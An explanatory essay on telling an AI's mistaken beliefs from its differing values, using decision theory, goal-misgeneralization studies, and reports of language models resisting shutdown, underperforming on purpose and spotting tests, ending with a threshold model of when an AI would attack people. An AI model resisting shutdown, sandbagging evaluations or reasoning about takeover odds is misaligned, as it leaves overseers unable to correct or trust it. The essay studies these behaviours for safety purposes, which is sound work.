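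Further choices can rule out the murderous agent. Suppose the AI could send grain to the region in advance, at no cost, which would halve the harm from a failed monsoon. The grain would raise the mistaken AI's score from 0.899 to 0.949 and the counterpart's by the same amount, so both would send it. The murderous agent would refuse, because the grain would halve what it hopes to gain.

Baccelli describes a version of Mr Smith whose preferences reverse in a similar way. If his wife died, he would give up all worldly concerns and prefer less money to more. Given a choice between a prize if she dies and the same prize if something impossible happens, he would choose the second, because he would hate to receive the money after her death. An observer who took his bets at face value would have to conclude that he thought the impossible event more likely than her death. No false belief would lead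 someone who always prefers more money to bet this way.

A false belief also can't produce the same choices as an attitude to risk that changes with the agent's circumstances. Baccelli imagines that Mr Smith would become more cautious as a widower, so that he would value a prize at its square root if his wife died and at its full amount if she lived. He again thinks her survival and death equally likely. He can bet for a prize of 100 either on her death or on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she lives. The bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the one-in-ten event. If the prize is only 9, the bets are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he bets on her death. Judged by his bets alone, he seems to think her death is less likely than the other event when the prize is 100, but more likely when it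 is 9.

A false belief therefore corresponds to one specific change in values, which multiplies everything at stake in a state by the same number. If an AI instead cared fully about the first thousand deaths from a failed monsoon but very little about the next million, no belief about the monsoon would lead an AI with the original stated utility to make all the same choices.

The exchange also fails when the counterpart is certain. Tsakas states it for beliefs that give every state some probability, which avoids dividing by zero. Suppose the monsoon were bound to fail and the counterpart knew it. The value it placed on success would no longer affect its decision, and it would release the particles only if it thought the cooling, deaths included, was at least as good as doing nothing. No positive multiple of −100 gives that result. An analyst who imagines a counterpart that knows how the monsoon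 will turn out, rather than one that knows the real odds, may therefore have to give it much worse values than the exchange would.

### Evidence that reaches both agents

A natural objection to the equivalence assumption is that a mistaken AI would stop if somebody showed it the facts. Whether this distinguishes it from an AI with different values depends on which facts it is shown.

Under Bayes' rule, an agent updates on evidence by multiplying its odds by the evidence's strength, which is how many times more likely the evidence is in one state than in the other. If both climate AIs agree on the strength of a report, they multiply their odds by the same number. Their odds still differ by a factor of 999, and the altered values still exactly offset that difference.

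The mistaken AI starts with odds of failure of 1 to 999. It considers a failed monsoon 100 times as bad as success is good, so it will stop once the odds of failure pass 1 to 100. That takes evidence more than 9.99 times as likely if the monsoon is failing as if it isn't. The counterpart starts with even odds and considers a failed monsoon about a tenth as bad as success is good, so it will stop once the odds of failure pass 9.99 to 1, which takes evidence of the same strength. Both AIs would therefore continue after reports of weakening rains that are five times as likely if the monsoon is failing, and both would stop if the reports were 20 times as likely.

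So the mistaken AI's readiness to stop distinguishes it from agents with other utilities, but not from an exactly matched counterpart. An informed AI that valued success at 1.998 but a failed monsoon at only −0.001 would continue despite the reports that stopped the other two, until failure was about 2,000 times as likely as success. An AI that kept its aircraft flying after the first bad news would be this sort of agent, with even less concern for the deaths than the exchange requires.

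The two AIs stop making the same choice if they receive facts that are new to only one of them. Suppose somebody gives both AIs the complete historical rainfall records, which raise the mistaken AI's estimate from 0.001 to 0.5. It now cancels the release, while its counterpart, which already knew the odds, goes ahead. Records that exist before the release can have this effect, but reports that arrive once the rains begin to weaken will usually be new to both AIs.

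The two agents might also interpret the evidence differently. An AI with a false rainfall model could misread later rainfall data for the same reason that it misjudged the original risk. If it treats reports with a true strength of 20 as having a strength of 2, its estimate of the odds of failure rises only to 2 to 999, and it carries on. The counterpart reads the reports correctly and stops. In this case the AI that cares about people does more damage than the one that hardly cares about them, and an analyst who modelled the mistake as a preference would underestimate the danger.

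### One danger or every danger

Suppose the mistaken AI also runs a health service and could close a hospital. The savings are worth +1, but some patients would certainly die, which the AI values at −100. Its false belief is about rain, not hospitals, so it scores closing the hospital at −99 and keeps it open.

An analyst might describe the informed counterpart as an AI that cares a thousand times less about deaths. Such an AI would value the patients' deaths at −0.1, score the closure at 0.9 and shut the hospital. The counterpart would not shut it, so the description leads to the wrong prediction about the patients, even though it leads to the right one about the monsoon.

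The exact counterpart would keep the hospital open. The exchange multiplies its values by 1.998 if the monsoon can withstand the particles and by 0.002 if it cannot, so closing the hospital is worth about −197.8 in the first case and −0.198 in the second, an average of −99. This agent cares almost a thousand times more about the patients in the first case than in the second, although the monsoon has nothing to do with the hospital. Such values are mathematically possible, but it is hard to see why any design or training process would produce them.

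An analyst can model a mistaken AI as having different values that lead to exactly the same choices. This keeps the right predictions but only describes the mistaken AI in a stranger way. Modeling the AI as indifferent to death everywhere is simpler, but it exaggerates the danger wherever the AI's beliefs are accurate. If an AI manages ten projects and has a false belief about one of them, its mistake threatens the people affected by that project, while general indifference could threaten the people affected by all ten.

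Economists have a similar difficulty when they predict human behaviour outside the setting in which they observed it. In Tsakas's example, Guillain-Barré syndrome has paralysed a man, and nobody knows whether he will recover within a year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she might instead think the chance is only 10% and value money 81 times as much if he recovers.

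Both descriptions predict the same decisions about insurance, but they can give quite different predictions about whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Tsakas points out that in the holiday case, a researcher needs to know what she actually believes.

### Options that no belief can justify

Some choices make no sense under any belief. Suppose the climate AI has two designs for the release. Design A is worth 1 if it succeeds and −100 if the monsoon fails, while design B is worth 0.5 and −120. Design A has the higher expected utility whatever probability the AI assigns to failure.

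Savage stated the general principle in a 1950 letter to the economist Paul Samuelson, writing that any sane person will prefer one action to another if it never turns out worse and might turn out better. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), Samuelson had thought expected utility was merely a convenient approximation, but this sentence finally persuaded him that rational choices have to obey it.

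The AI's stated utility ranks design A above design B in both states, so if the AI chooses B, a false belief about the monsoon cannot be the reason. Multiplying the values in each state by a positive number cannot explain the choice either, because A still ranks above B in both. The AI may have made an error of judgement, such as misplacing a decimal point when it compared the designs. If it did not, its real utility differs from its stated one and ranks B above A in at least one state, perhaps because it values something about B that its stated utility leaves out.

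Before drawing this conclusion, the analyst has to list every state of the world the AI considers possible, including those in which it is wrong about what its own plans would do. The test applies only to an option that is worse in all of them. For example, the AI might wrongly believe that the particles in design B will fall harmlessly out of the air within a week. It then considers possible a state in which B is the better design, and its false belief explains the choice.

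For some errors of judgement, an analyst can still describe an informed AI that would make the same choice. If an AI knows that the chance of failure is 0.5 but forgets to count the deaths, it will score the release at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and go ahead, as would an informed AI that placed no value on those lives. But the analyst has to construct the informed AI's utility function separately, by working out what the mistaken AI overlooked.

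### Recovering the real belief

Baccelli (2019) writes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that ordinary choices identify a belief and a utility only as a pair. Economists have therefore looked for other kinds of choice that would separate the two. These also show where a mistaken agent would choose differently from an agent that has different values but makes the same ordinary choices.

Karni and Schmeidler's method is to find out what the agent would prefer if new information gave it particular odds. Their example is a football fan deciding whether to watch a match in an open stadium or at home on television. Suppose the fan will go to the stadium only if the forecast gives less than a 10% chance of rain. At 10%, the two options are equally good, so getting wet must be nine times as bad for the fan as sunshine in the stadium is good. If the fan sets off without seeing a forecast,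 their own estimate of the chance of rain must be below 10%.

The same method would distinguish the two climate AIs. Suppose both accept a forecast that the chance of a failed monsoon is 5%. The mistaken AI would score the release at 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 and call it off, while its counterpart would score it at about 1.89 and proceed. Their choices still match after evidence that shifts both agents' odds by the same factor, but not after evidence that brings them to the same odds.

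Karni and Schmeidler's full theory also requires that the fan be able to compare watching in the stadium in the rain with watching at home while the sun shines. They admit that it is hard to imagine anyone facing that choice, because nobody can choose the weather.

An analyst can also tell a false belief from a different value when the agent can influence events, an approach economists associate mainly with Drèze. Suppose the climate AI can halve the chance of a failed monsoon by taking a precaution that reduces the value of a successful release by a tenth. The mistaken AI thinks the precaution would lower the chance from 0.001 to 0.0005. Its score would fall from 0.899 to about 0.85, so it skips the precaution. The counterpart expects the chance to fall from 0.5 to 0.25, which would raise its score to about 1.30, so it takes the precaution. The counterpart cares far less about the deaths,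 but it guards against them because it knows the danger is real. An analyst who studied only the decision to release would miss this difference.

Baccelli argues that such influence is not the only way to recover beliefs from choices, though he reports that many theorists thought it was. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019), he adds that it is not generally sufficient either. One complication is that an agent may like or dislike a state for its own sake. Adding the same amount to every utility in a state doesn't change choices between acts that don't affect the odds, but it does change how much the agent will give up to change the odds. If the counterpart liked the monsoon being fragile, it too might decline the precaution.

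A researcher can also use influence over the outcome that the agent does not have. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, considers a supporter of the Democrats who has stated, for a reward, how likely their candidate is to win. The researcher then offers a choice between two coin tosses. The first either wins the supporter a prize and sends a donation to the Democratic campaign, or does neither. The second always does exactly one of the two. Because a donation makes a Democratic victory more likely, a supporter who chooses the first toss must value the prize more if the Democrats win. That preference would also have inflated the stated probability, so choosing the first toss shows that the supporter overstated the chance of victory. Choosing the second shows that they understated it. The method reveals the direction of the error but not its size.

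To identify the belief itself, Tsakas adds a second uncertainty, called a proxy. The paralysed man joins a drug trial, and his wife knows that he is equally likely to receive the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he had. Her bets about the drug, assuming either that he recovers or that he doesn't, can therefore reveal her beliefs without her feelings about his health affecting the bets.

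Suppose these bets show that she thinks there is an 80% chance he had the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he does not. If x is her overall probability that he recovers, then

0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5

so x is 0.25. Of that 0.25, a fifth, or 0.05, belongs to the case in which he recovers on the placebo. The placebo has a total probability of 0.5, so she thinks his chance of recovery on the placebo is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 10%. A placebo should make no difference to his recovery, so this is also what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial. Once the researcher has the belief, her ordinary bets reveal her utilities as well.

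The method requires four conditions. The wife must have no stake in the proxy once she knows her husband's condition. Some part of the proxy, here the placebo, must give her no information about his recovery. She must accept the announced odds of 50%. Finally, she must think the drug makes a difference, since otherwise every value of x would fit the equation. With more than two states, this fourth condition becomes that her beliefs about the proxy in the different states must be linearly independent. Tsakas proves that, given the other three conditions, a researcher can identify her belief if and only if the fourth condition holds.

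Bets can test whether she thinks the drug matters, but they cannot confirm the other three conditions. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which also replaces a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend. The method depends heavily on the announced odds. A woman who gave her husband a 90% overall chance of recovery could make all the same bets if her values differed in the right way, but she would have to believe that he had a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76% chance of receiving the drug, when the trial's organisers have told her that it is 50%.

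## Whether tests can tell a mistake from a preference

The economists' methods for recovering beliefs assume that an agent's choices follow correctly from its beliefs and values. But an AI can make errors of judgement, so an observer has to infer what it wants, what it believes and how well it reasons from the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of behaviour is enough to do this.

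They study inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. To make the inference as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer then only has to split this behaviour into a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's skills, biases and false beliefs.

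The observer, who sees the climate AI release the particles whenever it can, could explain this in three ways that all predict exactly the same behaviour. The AI may be perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. It may always pick the worst action available, with a reward of −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. Or it may have no preferences, with a reward of 0 for every action and a planner that is a fixed set of habits.

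Any reward function fits the evidence if the observer can choose the planner freely. An AI that tried to serve somebody based on this evidence would be taking a large risk, because whatever it did, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest account can be wrong

The usual way to reject such absurd accounts is to prefer the simplest account that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running an account's planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so the shortest program for any account can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.

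Suppose that description takes 1,000 lines of code. Each absurd account needs those 1,000 lines and a few more, for example to give a reward for whatever the program does. A sensible account must specify what the agent values, where it goes wrong and by how much, which probably takes many more lines. People will pay more or less for something after seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

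An observer who favors the simplest explanation of an AI's behavior cannot even distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a climate AI tries to protect people and occasionally fails, the observer can also describe it as trying to kill them and usually failing. To do this, the observer reverses every reward and has the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives. The actions stay the same, and the program that describes the AI hardly gets longer.

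The argument about reversed goals holds in any ordinary programming language, although somebody could invent a language in which the right account was the shortest. The claim that sensible accounts are long is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even in one person over time.

To choose between accounts of an agent's behavior, an observer needs a normative assumption, a premise about the agent's goals or reasoning that observation cannot supply. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake. A common one in this field is that an agent chooses better actions more often and makes its errors at random. But a climate AI with a bad rainfall model makes the same error every time, so an observer who assumed random errors would conclude that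 it cared little about the resulting deaths. The equivalence assumption leaves out errors altogether. An analyst can adopt it for convenience but cannot confirm it by watching the AI.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in training AIs to be honest, described in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose developers train an AI to judge whether code works, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. The AI might learn to report whether the code works, or to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes no errors during training, both approaches get perfect scores. They give different answers only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

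Friedl and colleagues prove that if training does not favour one equally capable agent over another, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer, even when all the feedback was correct. So a tester who asks the climate AI whether it expected the monsoon to fail can't count on its training to guarantee an honest answer. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest answers are likely, and it applies only to training that judges an AI by its behaviour.

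### Changing what the AI knows

Experimenters can learn more by intervening than by watching. They change what the AI knows, keep its incentives fixed, and see whether it acts differently. If the climate AI cancels the release after receiving an accurate rainfall forecast, the natural conclusion is that it had made a factual error. But it might instead have valued releases made in ignorance and disliked informed ones. Experimenters rule this out by making the mild normative assumption that learning about rain does not change what an AI values.

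If the AI goes ahead despite the forecast, it may not care about the deaths, but it may also have disbelieved the forecast or made an error of judgement. The method is therefore better at revealing errors of fact than at proving an AI has a harmful preference.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

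The agent might have wanted the coin and misjudged where it was, or it might have wanted to reach the end. The coin was visible on the screen, so the agent had the information it needed to locate it. But it might have learned to expect the coin at the end wall whatever the screen showed.

Langosco and colleagues looked for evidence inside the agent, which had two parts. An actor chose the moves, and a critic estimated how much reward lay ahead, which is roughly the closest thing such a simple system has to a belief. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were far higher at the end than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. Taken alone, this looks like an error of fact, because the critic predicted the reward in the wrong place.

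The team then let the agent pass through the end wall. If it had wanted the reward and expected to find it at the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. It ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic's mistaken estimate therefore does not explain the actor's behaviour. Either a desire to move right or a habit of doing so would explain it. An analyst who modelled the agent as wanting to reach the wall would have predicted the earlier runs correctly but not these.

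Langosco and colleagues also tried a statistical test for telling goals from habits. They compared whether an agent's path across a small grid fitted better with seeking one particular square or with following a fixed routine. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised its moves and got stuck when it started somewhere new.

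The test works because the researchers considered only simple goals, one for each square, and they admit that it would be hard to apply in complex environments. It also doesn't check for false beliefs. An agent that thought the prize was still in the old place would take the same path as one that wanted to be there.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level taught the agent to find them anywhere. But these results don't settle what was wrong with the original agent, because retraining can change an agent's expectations and goals at the same time.

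*CoinRun* (2023) comes closer to changing only the agent's information. Its agent kept learning on levels with moved coins, without any information about reward there, and correctly pursued the coin. But this agent used a different learning algorithm, so its success is weak evidence of what the first agent wanted.

### The dispute over shutdown

Language models are easier to test this way, because experimenters can give them a new fact or instruction in a sentence. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported experiments by the safety group Palisade Research in which models worked through simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

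The experimenters then told the models to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. A model might interfere because it prefers to keep running, or because it wrongly infers that the user cares more about the maths than about the shutdown.

Critics suggested the second explanation as soon as Palisade announced its first results, so the July 2025 report included tests with clearer instructions. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when the instructions said to allow it even if the task was unfinished. In another test, a message said the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown. Every model tested then interfered substantially more often, although Schlatter and colleagues thought the models had probably recognised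 the story as fiction.

Soon afterwards, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* described a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's, which counted only successful interference.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
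| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths | 100% |

In the first three versions, the model had the same maths to finish and the same reason, if any, to stay on. Only the information about the user's wishes changed, and the resistance disappeared. The fourth version gave the model more reason to protect itself, but it still complied. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance, and that the experiment was better evidence of accident risk than of misalignment.

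The result is strong evidence against a powerful desire to survive, but it doesn't rule out a weak or rare one. A model that resisted on average once in every 1,000 runs would have about a 37% chance of complying in all 1,000.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post raised a more serious objection. A model might understand from the start that staying on would help it finish its task, but give clear orders more weight than the task. Clearer instructions would then make it allow shutdown, even though they corrected no mistake. The last version in the table doesn't rule this out, because a model that has finished its maths no longer needs to stay on.

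A reader of Palisade's report proposed a third explanation. Developers train reasoning models on tasks that a program grades, and the models may act as if such a grader were always present. The reader rewrote the instructions so that allowing the shutdown would earn the points. With the new instructions, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini avoided it once.

Another reader pointed out that a model might behave this way because it falsely believes a grader is watching, which would be a mistake, or it might know there is no grader and not care, which would be a preference. The rewritten instructions would work equally well in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to convince the model that nobody was grading it.

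Palisade and Google DeepMind got different results partly because they worded their instructions differently. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer wordings in its own test, but they worked less well than the wordings it already had. Google DeepMind had also noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown. The strict standard counted such a run as resistance even though the model meant to obey.

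The disagreement continued into 2026. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later Palisade study of thirteen models. The three most capable resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A request to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if that interrupted the task left the rate at 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

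Thorstad argues that most of the remaining problem comes from one model on one task that involved no significant harm. That is a good reason not to generalise to catastrophes. But ambiguity does not easily explain the 67%, because that instruction had already said which order took priority. Grok 4 may have given its task more weight than an ordinary order. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported similar behaviour in a robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions again reduced the resistance, but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

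### What an experiment really changes

Experimenters can easily change more than they intend. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), studied models that deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test. The models read a document stating that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have some of its abilities removed. In the original version, DeepSeek's R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its written reasoning suggested that it had misread the instructions and thought the user wanted a low score.

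Gerson and Aditya then clarified what the user wanted while keeping the penalty for a high score. R1's rate fell to 4.2%, close to its failure rate when it had every reason to do well, and o3's fell from 31.6% to 0%. They concluded that confusion fully explained both models' behaviour.

That conclusion is too strong. The clarified version also made the document longer and moved the penalty to a list of past changes at the bottom, with a note saying models would not see it. The models may have understood the user better, but may also have paid less attention to the penalty. The evidence is better for R1, whose reasoning the researchers could read, than for o3, whose full reasoning OpenAI does not release.

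In a companion study, *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson call this a general difficulty with such experiments. They also found that one behaviour can have several causes. When asked to improve a company's email to investors, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 revealed that company's involvement in mass surveillance in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 35% when the researchers removed the ethically troubling details, and it approached zero only when they also removed several other reasons for the behaviour. A drop in bad behaviour after a clarification therefore doesn't show that confusion was the only cause.

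Researchers can also mislead themselves when the behaviour is rare. Suppose they keep adjusting a scenario that includes a threat of shutdown until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. The misbehaviour will probably become less common even if avoiding shutdown was not the reason for it, because the researchers tuned every other detail with the threat in place.

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to avoid this by tuning their scenarios on random combinations of features. They varied 12 features independently across 11 scenarios and collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models. Six features should matter to a model that acts strategically, including whether its goals conflict with people's and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date and instructions to avoid misaligned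 behaviour.

The two groups of features had about equal influence. A conflict of goals multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, and more capable models seemed more sensitive to it. This is evidence that confusion doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, since a model that was only confused would have no particular reason to misbehave more when it had more to gain. But AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that the conflict might simply have made the opportunity to misbehave more noticeable.

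### When a model suspects a test

Keeping the incentives fixed is harder if the model doubts that they are real. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge, according to an AI judge that read its reasoning for Google DeepMind. With an advance instruction to comply, it failed less often, but it had this suspicion in 89% of the failures. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may treat the shutdown as an obstacle the puzzle-setter wants it to overcome. Its resistance is then weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the shutdown was real.

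Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. Schlatter and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that models protected themselves more often when they stated that the situation was real. If the climate AI suspected a test, it might cancel a release that it would carry out in a real situation, and the experimenters would wrongly conclude that the rainfall data had persuaded it.

Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that only notices something artificial from one that works out what the testers are measuring and acts accordingly. In the email experiment, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a possible test, so they think it had only noticed the artificiality. This comparison can only detect suspicions that the model wrote down.

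Asking the model afterwards may not help either. *Model Incrimination* (2026) found that a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, took shortcuts partly because it tended to prefer less effort, but the researchers could not confidently tell whether it believed it was going against the user's wishes.

In one game, the model found a secret number by reading the file that contained it. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that?* points out that the model gave contradictory answers about whether this was legitimate. It said yes 80% of the time when asked about its own conduct immediately afterwards, but never when shown the same record as though from outside. The reader doubts that the model was lying and suggests that its judgement depended on the context. If so, the model may have had no stable belief for the experimenters to discover.

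### Looking inside the model

A probe of a model's internal activity might provide evidence that behaviour cannot. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only training based on behaviour. But researchers first have to show that the probe detects what they think it does.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why deception probes are hard to check. Researchers need examples in which they already know whether a model was lying or mistaken, which requires knowing what it believed. An observer can often infer what an animal believes from its actions, because what the animal wants is fairly clear. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain.

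A prompt can also change a model's beliefs when the researchers only meant to make it lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini admit that it wasn't. The effect was much weaker when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues think Gemini had probably come to believe the first prompt, though an experimenter might record its answers as lies. A probe trained on such examples could learn to label honest errors as deception.

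Written reasoning is a useful substitute in some cases. Smith and colleagues count a model's explicit statement that it intends to deceive as good evidence, and they note that the models of 2025 still seemed to need written reasoning for complicated deception. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour, and later models may be able to plan deception without writing it down.

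Suppose researchers had a reliable probe for beliefs about rainfall, and it showed that the climate AI had the true odds of a failed monsoon when it released the particles. They could then rule out an error of fact, but they would still have to find out whether the AI had used those odds, since it might have left the deaths out of its plan by mistake. In the CoinRun agent, for example, the critic's estimate was easy to read but did not explain the actor's moves.

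If the probe found no sign of the true odds, the researchers would learn less, because the AI might not know them or might hold them in a form the probe could not detect. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often makes one kind of attack. An opponent can learn to expect the attack, but the program may contain nothing that represents it, because each move comes from a separate search through the possible positions.

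## How overconfidence changes predictions about conflict and deals

An AI deciding whether to turn against people has to estimate its own chance of winning, and it can get that estimate wrong. According to Shulman, the likelihood of an attack depends mainly on how the AI's expected utility from cooperating compares with what it could expect from attacking, allowing for both success and failure. Let C, S and F be the AI's utilities for cooperation, a successful attack and a failed one, and let p be the chance of success as the AI sees it. An attack is then worth pS + (1 − p)F to the AI, which is more than C when

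p > (C − F) ÷ (S − F)

The right-hand side is the AI's threshold for attacking. It is close to 1 if cooperation is almost as good as victory, or if failure would be far worse than either.

Shulman drew a fairly reassuring conclusion about AIs that could plausibly threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning. An AI that is less likely to succeed also has less reason to attack, but only if it knows that its chance is low.

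### An AI that overrates its chances

Suppose an AI scores a successful attack at 1, a failed one at 0 and cooperation at 0.6, so it attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 0.6. It believes its chance is 0.7, so it attacks. If its true chance is 0.3, the attack is a mistake by the AI's own scores, because the attack's expected value is 0.3 and cooperation is worth 0.6.

An informed counterpart that scores success and failure as the mistaken AI does knows its chance of success is 0.3, so it attacks only if it values cooperation below 0.3. Suppose it values cooperation at 0.2. The table compares this counterpart with the mistaken AI and two simpler models of the mistaken AI. The last two columns give the average result if 100 AIs of each kind had the opportunity to attack.

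| | Believed chance | True chance | Value of cooperation | Attacks | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken AI | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 100 | 30 |
| Model that takes its belief as true | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 100 | 70 |
| Model with accurate beliefs and the original values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed counterpart | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 100 | 30 |

An analyst who assumes the AI's belief is true predicts the attacks but expects more than twice as many takeovers as would happen. One who gives the AI accurate beliefs and keeps its original values predicts no attacks. An analyst who uses the informed counterpart, which has accurate beliefs but different values, correctly predicts the number of attacks and takeovers but is likely to choose the wrong way to prevent the attacks.

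As in the climate example, learning the true odds would stop the mistaken AI from attacking but not its counterpart. Developers would have to change the counterpart's values so that it valued cooperation more or victory less. They could also offer either AI a better deal. On a scale where both AIs value victory at 1 and defeat at 0, the counterpart would accept any deal it valued above 0.3, whereas the mistaken AI would hold out for one worth more than 0.7. If offered a deal worth 0.5, which either AI would value as much as an even chance of winning, the counterpart would accept but the mistaken AI would attack.

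The analyst could predict the demanded payment correctly by using the exact exchange between beliefs and values, since the resulting agent also demands 0.7. But that agent values the same payment more than five times as much when its attack would have succeeded as when it would have failed, and telling it the true odds would not change its behavior.

### How well AI models judge their own chances

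Language models usually overrate themselves, at least on programming tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine small contracts. Each contract paid $1 if the model's code worked and cost it $1 if the code failed, while declining paid nothing. For a model that cares only about expected money, the attack rule gives a threshold of (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. The researchers chose contracts that each model had an even chance of completing, so a model that accepted all of them would break even on average.

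Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Given those predictions, the models' choices roughly maximized expected utility. The error was in their beliefs about their own abilities, as in the example of the overconfident attacker.

Some models learned more from failure than others. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's estimates barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. After failing about half the time, all the models still predicted success on more than half of the contracts.

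Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much more than its stated confidence, which Barkan and colleagues take as a sign of risk aversion. But its real confidence might have fallen further than its stated confidence, which could have led to the same choices. The researchers acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not guide its decisions, although it predicted those decisions well.

Later tests found the same bias. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2-Codex attempted a set of hard programming tasks and afterward estimated its chance of having succeeded at 73% on average, but its actual success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and achieved 27%. In October, *Blind Spots* (2026) reported that models overestimated their success by 13 to 41 percentage points before they began. GLM-5.2, a large model,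 had the smallest gap. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell.

Taking over the world would be harder than any of these tasks, so the gap might be even wider. But a model that overrates its code doesn't necessarily overrate its chances against a government, and nobody can safely test this. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* offers some reassurance that AIs tend to understand the world well in situations where the risk of takeover is high. They could still misjudge their own abilities, though. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were often no better at predicting their own success, although Claude models were improving.

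AIs could also be right about their chances on average and still attack too often. Suppose 100 AIs each have a true chance of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, so none of them would attack if it knew the odds. If half of them put their chance at 0.3 and half at 0.7, their average estimate is correct, but the 50 optimists attack. Random errors add attacks when the true chance is below the threshold and prevent some when it is above.

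### When an AI underrates its chances

Suppose the AI with a threshold of 0.6 believes an attack has a 0.3 chance of succeeding when the real chance is 0.7. It cooperates, although attacking would serve its goals better. This mistake makes people safer while it lasts.

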